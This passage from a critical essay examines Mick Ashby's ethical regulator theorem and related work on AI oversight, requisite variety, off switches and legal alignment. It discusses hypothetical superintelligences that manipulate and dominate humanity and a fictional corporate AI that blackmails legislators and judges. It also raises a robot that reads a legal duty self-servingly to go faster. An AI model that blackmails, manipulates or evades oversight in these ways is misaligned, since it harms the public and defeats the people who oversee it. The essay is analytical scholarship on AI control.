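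The derivation also assumes that designers leave out everything the requirements do not demand. Mick Ashby doesn't prove this, and in his explanation designers only "tend" to optimise for effectiveness, which is too weak to support a guarantee. For example, programmers often keep logs because they help find bugs, and a bank wants tamper-proof cash machines because it would otherwise lose money. Designers can also add protections that no customer asked for because of professional codes, existing laws or their own conscience.

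The claim is plausible as a tendency. His example is Google's decision to leave Android security updates to the phone manufacturers, who had little reason to pay for them, and he cites a finding that 87% of Android devices were insecure in 2015. People who commission systems should write down the protections they want, but that is not enough. The House committee's report, for example, has a section titled "MCAS Did Not Meet Its Own Design Requirements".

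### Six levels and two futures

The 2020 paper also sorts systems into six levels, using IsEthical to divide superintelligent systems, those far more intelligent than any human, into two kinds.

| Level | Systems | What the cybernetician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple | Observes or uses the system |
| 2 | Complex | Participates in it |
| 3 | Ethical | Designs it |
| 4 | Superintelligent | Stares incredulously as it redesigns itself |
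| 5 | Super-ethical: superintelligent and ethically adequate | Is protected by it |
| 6 | Super-unethical: superintelligent and ethically inadequate | Is manipulated to obey it |

The levels do not form a single scale. The first two measure complexity, the third adds ethics, the fourth measures intelligence, and the last two subdivide the fourth. Mick Ashby describes inadequate superintelligent systems as starting at Level 4 and evolving into Level 6, although by his definitions they are at Level 6 from the start. He corrected a different mistake in a 2022 conference paper, writing that he should have classified regulators instead of systems because simple regulators often control complex systems.

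Based on this classification, Ashby argues that superintelligence could arrive before anyone learns to build ethical systems, because it does not depend on that knowledge. If ethically adequate systems come first, he predicts that they will develop into super-ethical systems that protect humanity and the biosphere. Otherwise, he expects super-unethical systems to dominate humanity and destroy the biosphere, making the first outcome permanently unreachable. He wants laws against Levels 4 and 6.

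Mick Ashby's grandfather, W. Ross Ashby, wrote in his journal around 1952 that machines might solve social problems with "an intelligence that is not our own". But two pages later he asked who could resist propaganda from a machine with an IQ of a million.

Part of the forecast is true by definition. If every system is either adequate or inadequate, so is every superintelligent system. The warning that intelligence can arrive without ethics is reasonable, though it does not follow from the definitions. Mick Ashby only asserts the rest. A system is inadequate if it falls short on a single requisite, so a superintelligence with a gap in its audit trail counts as super-unethical, but the definition does not imply that it would try to dominate anybody. He gets from "inadequate" to "evil" by appealing to "inevitable ethical polarization pressures", without saying what these pressures are or why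 they are inevitable. His example of a fictional corporation, Googlevil, whose AI searches its user profiles for material to blackmail legislators and judges, shows how a malicious system might gain power, but he assumes the malice from the start.

Dividing systems into two kinds also does not limit the world to two possible futures. Adequate and inadequate superintelligences could exist side by side and restrain each other, or people could contain a flawed one while they repaired it. An early success might do little to determine the outcome, because one laboratory could build an ethical system and another could build an unethical superintelligence days later. Ashby also assumes that an adequate system will stay adequate while it redesigns itself, but ensuring this is one of the hardest parts of the problem.

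The good future Ashby hopes for is hard to reconcile with his account of ethics, in which an ethical machine obeys modules that a human organisation issues. He hopes that benevolent super-ethical systems will rule humanity, potentially for eternity, and he thinks people will probably lose control when superintelligence arrives. But human lawmakers, with all the faults he finds in them, would still rule if the machines obeyed human law. If the machines made the law themselves, obeying it would no longer limit what they do.

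### The third-order regulator

In the 2020 paper, Mick Ashby proposed classifying the study of ethical systems as "third-order cybernetics". In *Problems with Abstract Observers and Advantages of a Model-Centric Cybernetics Paradigm* (2022), he tried to derive this third order from the basic parts of a regulator. The orders come from Heinz von Foerster, who called the cybernetics of observed systems first-order and the cybernetics of observing systems second-order. Mick Ashby counts models instead of observers and builds his regulator in three stages.

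1. **R1, the simple regulator**, has a purpose, a model M1 of the system it regulates, an observer that feeds data to the model, a decision-maker and a control channel. He infers the need for M1 from the title claim of the good regulator theorem, with the weakness that the first section described.
2. **R2, the reflexive regulator**, contains R1 and adds a model M2 of itself. A two-armed robot with such a model can notice that one arm has failed and carry on with the other. The committee that sets American interest rates needs to know when it will next meet, because that is its next chance to correct a mistake.
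3. **R3, the ethical regulator**, contains R2 and adds a model M3 of acceptable behaviour. It inspects each intended action before the regulator carries it out, and vetoes the unacceptable ones.

The W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive gives the check as two formulas. For an intended action A and the first observer's report on the system, O1(S), the predicted outcome is A′ = M1(O1(S), A). The regulator then evaluates M3(A′). If the result is unacceptable, the third decision-maker vetoes A and forces the regulator to plan again.

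Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a parked van on a road with a solid centre line, which it may not legally cross. R1 proposes steering round the van. The camera detects the van and the line, and M1 predicts that the car would cross the line. M3 contains the rule against this, so R3 vetoes the action, and the car replans and waits.

Now suppose the paint is worn and the software classifies the solid line as broken. M1 predicts that the car will cross a broken line into an empty lane, which M3 permits, so there is no veto and the car breaks the law. M3 contains the right rule and R3 applies it correctly, but to a false prediction. The check can stop a bad choice when M1 predicts its outcome correctly, but not when an error in M1 makes the choice look acceptable.

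The Boeing software had the same weakness. If Boeing had added an R3 that relied on the same sensor, M1 would have predicted that lowering the nose would prevent a stall, and M3 would have approved. A second sensor helps because its reading can differ from the first. Mick Ashby could give R3 its own sensors and its own model of the world, and his requisites of truth and integrity suggest doing so, but in the 2022 construction R3 uses M1's prediction.

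According to the archive, A′ is generally a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities, so M3 also needs a rule for how much risk is acceptable. Overtaking a cyclist always carries a small chance of injury. If R3 vetoed every action with such a chance, the car could never overtake, and perhaps never drive. R3 might also veto standing still, because Mick Ashby wants it to be able to veto inaction. When every option carries some risk of breaking a rule, the regulator has to choose the least bad one, which it cannot do with a veto alone.

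### The dispute over a third order

Von Foerster had already rejected a third order. In an interview printed with his lecture *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (1991), he agreed that one was possible but said that "it would not create anything new". Second-order cybernetics already deals with concepts that apply to themselves, such as the purpose of "purpose", so reflecting once more leaves one in the same circle.

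Ranulph Glanville, another leading second-order cyberneticist, argued in his 2008 encyclopedia article *Second Order Cybernetics* that higher orders collapse. Somebody who studies a second-order system from the outside is doing ordinary first-order observation, even if they claim to have created a third-order system. Somebody who studies it as a participant creates a fourth order, which collapses into the second. Glanville allowed that there might be reasons to add orders, though he saw none.

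Mick Ashby replies that they were thinking only of observers of observers. A model of acceptable behaviour differs from a model of the world or of oneself, so R3 does not reduce to R1. He concludes that von Foerster's claim is "demonstrably false".

He is right that M3 contains something different, but M3 does not follow from the theorem he used to introduce M1. By that theorem, a regulator needs a model of what it regulates, so R3, which regulates R2, would need a model of R2. M3 instead divides outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable ones, as Conant and Ashby's goal set G already did. R3 therefore looks like a regulator with a second goal set that overrides the first. It also does not need the reflexive stage beneath it, since a microwave oven that will not run with its door open has a constraint and a veto but no model of itself.

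Mick Ashby also offers a "proof" that third-order cybernetics must exist. The engineer Leon Chua inferred from symmetry that there should be a fourth basic electrical component, the memristor, alongside the resistor, capacitor and inductor. Mick Ashby postulates a similar symmetry between theory and practice, in which each type of real regulator has its own order of cybernetics. He argues that because ethical regulators exist and second-order cybernetics leaves ethics optional, a third order must exist to describe them. This conclusion depends entirely on the postulate. Thrifty regulators also exist, and second-order cybernetics leaves thrift optional, but nobody would infer an order of cybernetics for them.

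The argument also depends on a narrow reading of second-order cybernetics. Von Foerster had called "Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics" an "outrageous" title, and in 2020 Mick Ashby took this as a strong sign that von Foerster thought ethics did not belong in second-order cybernetics. But von Foerster said in the same sentence that he was delighted with the title, and his lecture goes on to connect the two subjects. He says moral codes originate with people who see themselves as independent observers and tell others "Thou shalt", while ethics originates with people who see themselves as participants and can only tell themselves "I shall". He wanted ethics to stay implicit in what people say and do. By this distinction an ethical schema is a moral code, and R3 enforces it. Mick Ashby can fairly object that von Foerster's approach gives an engineer nothing to build, but the two men mean different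 things by both "ethics" and "order".

Ashby himself stops at three orders. Lawmakers who write the ethical schema could count as a fourth, since they regulate what R3 will allow. He rejects this because they write rules for many regulators at once and do not control them in real time, and because criminals ignore the rules.

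## Citations and standing, 2020 to 2026

### Who has cited the theorem

Few researchers appear to have cited Mick Ashby's work, and the two papers known to do so do not use the nine requisites. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collects limiting results from many fields, mostly as direct quotations. In the part on control theory, Yampolskiy quotes three sentences from Ashby's paper on crises, which the journal *Acta Europeana Systemica* published online in July 2020. In them, Ashby says that a model and a sufficient range of responses are not enough for effective regulation, "let alone ethical regulation". The 2017 abstract of *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* opens with the same passage.

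The quotation supports Yampolskiy less than its setting suggests. Mick Ashby thought two properties were insufficient and added seven more. The quoted passage introduces that proposed solution, but Yampolskiy stops quoting before he reaches it. He does warn readers that he is "forced to cherry-pick quotes" and asks them to read the originals.

Yampolskiy's second quotation, from the 2017 paper, is about treating the possibility of an ethically inadequate superintelligence "like a bomb that could destroy our planet". He uses it to support considering moratoriums and partial bans. Both men see the danger, but Mick Ashby hopes super-ethical systems will address it, while Yampolskiy concludes that no safe design for a superintelligence exists. If Yampolskiy is right, nobody can build a super-ethical system, but he doesn't examine the requisites to show this. He argues partly that people cannot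 model a superintelligence, and he thinks Ross Ashby proved that they would have to model it to control it. His reading of Ross Ashby's proof relies on the title of the 1970 paper, which overstates what the paper proves.

The other citation is more incidental. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2020 and 2022 papers together, in one clause about how an Ashby box builds and rebuilds its own function. An Ashby box, named after Ross Ashby, is a small machine used in teaching whose responses depend on its internal state as well as its input.

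Their argument conflicts with Mick Ashby's first requisite, purpose, although they don't discuss it. They want to understand intelligence as good regulation without purpose, and one of their examples is Daisyworld, James Lovelock's simulated planet. Dark daisies warm the planet, pale ones cool it, and the balance between them keeps the temperature steady, although no daisy has a goal. If Daisyworld contains an effective regulator, purpose is not necessary for effective regulation. Mick Ashby could reply that nothing in Daisyworld chooses an action, so it contains no regulator in his sense.

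As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent proof, test or critique of the theorem, and no organisation is known to certify systems with it. In March 2024, volunteer editors added a warning that the theorem's online encyclopedia article might contain original research. The article still carries a warning, and its only references are to Mick Ashby's papers and the 1970 paper. The 1970 paper had more than 1,700 citations by 2024, according to Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*.

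The journal *Systems* peer-reviewed the 2020 version of *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* and classed it as a concept paper. In the acknowledgements, Mick Ashby thanks several well-known cyberneticians, including Stuart Umpleby and Bernard Scott. But even closely related work can leave the theorem out. *Towards Fourth-Order Cybernetics in AI Governance* (Jiříčková, 2025) uses higher-order cybernetics to design a scheme for small companies and does not cite Mick Ashby. In this scheme, a company revises its own rules for AI as it learns. For example, a lender might change its risk thresholds after customers complain or the economy shifts. Mick Ashby's regulator cannot revise its ethical schema, because he leaves the rules to lawmakers. Jiříčková's scheme is untested, and the paper calls for case studies to find out whether it reduces incidents.

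### Requisite variety in machine ethics

Nadisha-Marie Aliman, whom Mick Ashby also thanks, had already applied his grandfather's results to machine ethics in a different way. In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, Aliman and Kester (2019) consider an AI that maximises a utility function, which scores how desirable each option is. They infer from the good regulator theorem that this function must model human ethical intuitions, and from the law of requisite variety that it must reflect the variety of those intuitions.

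They treat the problem as one of security, in which an attacker knows what most people consider wrong and searches for cases that the function scores incorrectly. If the function ignores a feature that affects people's judgements, the attacker can construct two cases that differ only in that feature. People will judge them differently, but the function has to give both cases the same score.

A function U(s′) that scores only the resulting state s′, as in classical utilitarianism, is easy to attack. A surgeon might remove a crushed leg to save a patient, and a torturer might remove a healthy one. If s′ records only that a person is alive and has lost a leg, U(s′) scores both acts the same. Aliman and Kester draw on dyadic morality, a psychological theory that people condemn an act more strongly the more they see an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable victim. They conclude that the function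 should also take in the starting state s and the action a, and should depend on who is judging.

Aliman and Kester build the score in two steps. One function combines the event with the judge's bodily sensations, memories and sensory input to produce a mental state, and a second function turns that state into a number. They concede that people could not score every possible event this way, so they look for approximations, which a society would update at regular intervals, much as it holds votes.

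The security argument is sound, but it doesn't need the 1970 theorem, which concerns a regulator's actions, not a scoring rule. The argument shows that the function must separate cases that people judge differently, but not that those judgements are right. A function that modelled bodily feelings faithfully would copy the harsh verdicts people reach when tired or angry and later regret.

Aliman and Kester, like Mick Ashby, take their standard from society, but they use its intuitions rather than its laws. Their function also ranks options, so it could identify the least bad one, which the veto of Ashby's third-order regulator could not. Ashby's approach has a practical advantage because laws are already written down. Yampolskiy also quotes Aliman and Kester, and objects that people have to control machines, so a machine's model of people doesn't provide the control needed.

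### The older results in AI oversight

Researchers who study the oversight of AI continue to use the results of 1956 and 1970 directly. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* applies them to language models that judge other models' output. Ross Ashby distinguished regulators that sense only errors from those that also sense the causes. The researchers similarly compare judges that see only an answer with judges that also see the material it should be consistent with. In one case, a user asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the question. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

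The researchers used three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, and measured balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5. On one benchmark, the judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, so in Mick Ashby's terms, more truth improved the scores more than more intelligence did.

A further experiment raises a problem for his effectiveness formula. A system revised its answers after reading a judge's reports. When the judge had not seen the instructions, the share of the instructions' constraints that the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers told the system to revise without a report, the share reached 87%. The formula cannot represent a misinformed regulator being worse than none, because a product of numbers between 0 and 1 is never negative. It gives zero both to a regulator with no influence, which changes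 nothing, and to one with plenty of influence but no truth, which can do damage.

The researchers also wrote down 83 testable predictions before running their experiments. They tested 81. The results went in the predicted direction for 50 but met the numerical threshold for only 32, and most of the theory's quantitative predictions failed. Ross Ashby's ideas helped them decide what to vary but were a poor guide to the size of the effects. No one has yet tested the ethical regulator theorem this way.

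*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents inside companies, applies requisite variety to human oversight. An agent that chooses its own sequence of steps can go wrong in many ways, while an occasional audit allows only a few, late responses. The proposal cites recent work that reaches the same conclusion about companies that rely on such audits alone. It also criticizes cyberneticians for stating requirements for oversight without specifying the mechanisms to meet them. This criticism also applies to Mick Ashby's function IsEthical, for which he gives no procedure.

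*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which proposes a science of "agent cybernetics", also uses requisite variety as a founding theorem. It gives the law in logarithmic form, which depends on Ross Ashby's condition that no single response produces the same outcome against two disturbances. A working off switch violates this condition because it produces the same outcome whatever the agent was doing, so one response is enough to stop an agent with a million possible behaviours. The law therefore doesn't show that people cannot stop a system more complex than themselves. It is more relevant when they want to keep the system running and correct each mistake separately, since different mistakes then need different responses.

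The same paper defines a second-order regulator as one that reads another regulator's performance history and selects its next control law. Mick Ashby's third-order regulator has a narrower role: it vetoes individual actions and forces a new plan. An overseer with only these powers would have to block the same mistake every time the agent proposed it.

### Three successors to the 1970 theorem

Mick Ashby's predictability requisite is much stronger than the 1970 theorem. Three papers from 2025 contain proofs that might close some of this gap.

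Virgo and colleagues consider an agent coupled to an environment, whose task is to keep the pair within a set of acceptable states. If the agent succeeds, an observer can interpret each of its internal states as a belief about the environment, roughly that the environment is in a state from which the agent will keep succeeding. The agent's responses to its senses then count as updates to these beliefs. For instance, an observer could interpret a thermostat with its heating on as believing that the room is not yet too warm. The observer supplies the interpretation, and the belief may be trivial, since an agent that would succeed whatever the environment did needs only a belief that rules nothing out. The result therefore supports the predictability requisite only in a broad sense that even a simple thermostat satisfies.

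In *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion from stronger assumptions. They assume an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. They also assume that the agent comes within a set margin of the best possible success rate on every goal in a large family, including goals with many steps. They prove that an observer can approximately recover those probabilities from the agent's choices between goals.

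The method infers probabilities from a series of choices an agent makes between two goals. Suppose an action has a 30% chance of leading to a certain state. The experimenter lets the agent choose whether to aim to reach that state at most k times or more than k times in 100 attempts at the action. A perfect agent chooses the second goal when k is small and switches to the first when k reaches 30, which reveals the probability. A less capable agent may switch at a somewhat different point, which makes the estimate rougher, but the estimate improves as the agent masters longer goals. The researchers show that the probabilities cannot in general be recovered from agents that pursue only immediate, one-step goals.

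This theorem is the best support available for the predictability requisite, but it covers only regulators with very general abilities. The thermostat and most of the machines that Mick Ashby wants to certify have a narrow task, so it doesn't apply to them. The theorem also recovers a model of only the environment, whereas he requires a model of the regulator too.

In *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), Giulio Ruffini replaces entropy with algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given record. He treats the world and the regulator as one deterministic program, and counts a regulator as good if it makes the record of the world's output simpler. If the regulator shortens the record's description by Δ bits and shares M bits of information with the world, the probability of that world and regulator, given the record, is at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ). For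 example, if Δ is 100 and M is 20, the bound is a constant times 2⁻⁸⁰. Good regulation is therefore strong evidence that the regulator contains information about its world.

Unlike the 1970 proof, this works for a single record and needs no probabilities for the system's states. But it shows only that a regulator that lacks information about the system is unlikely, not that one is impossible. Sharing information with the system also doesn't mean that the regulator has a model that can rank actions. And the criterion has the same weakness as low entropy, because a heater that holds a room at 350°F meets it by producing a very simple record.

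None of the three theorems has an ethical conclusion, and a more accurate model of the world would help someone commit fraud as much as it would help someone audit accounts.

### AI that follows the law

The current proposal closest to Mick Ashby's comes from lawyers and AI researchers. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (January 2026), Noam Kolt and colleagues argue that the field of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as they should, has neglected law. They propose designing systems to comply with legal rules, adapting methods of legal interpretation to guide how systems reason, and using legal concepts as a model for addressing problems of trust and cooperation. Like Mick Ashby, they hold that law gives designers a public standard they did not invent, and that compliance should be designed into a system.

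Mick Ashby wants lawmakers to remove ambiguities from the law in advance, whereas Kolt and colleagues treat interpretation as part of following it. Under their approach, a delivery robot with a duty of "reasonable care" on an icy pavement would have to consider the duty's purpose and how courts have applied it, as a human courier's lawyer would. This approach is more realistic than Ashby's, but it gives the machine discretion. A robot under pressure to deliver on time might interpret the duty in whatever way lets it go faster, so somebody would need to check its interpretations as well as its actions.

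To handle conflicting laws, Mick Ashby relies on an order of priority and on switching to another country's modules at the border. This suits a car, which is in one country at a time, better than an online assistant, whose developer, servers and user may be in three different countries. Kolt and colleagues leave open which laws a particular system should follow, and list the evaluation of legal compliance in realistic settings as future work. Mick Ashby is more confident. According to the W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive, a third-order regulator can make an AI, robot or corporation "incapable of breaking laws without immediate detection". The car that misread a worn centre line is a counterexample, since its regulator would neither prevent the offence nor notice it.

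Kolt and colleagues want AI systems to follow rules that come from legitimate institutions and processes, a condition that Mick Ashby's 2020 definition lacks. This gives a designer grounds to reject the decrees of a dictatorship, which Ashby left to politics. But legitimacy concerns how a law is made, and an elected parliament can pass a cruel law by fair procedures. Someone also has to decide which governments are legitimate, and a company that sells its systems in a hundred countries has a commercial reason to judge their governments leniently.
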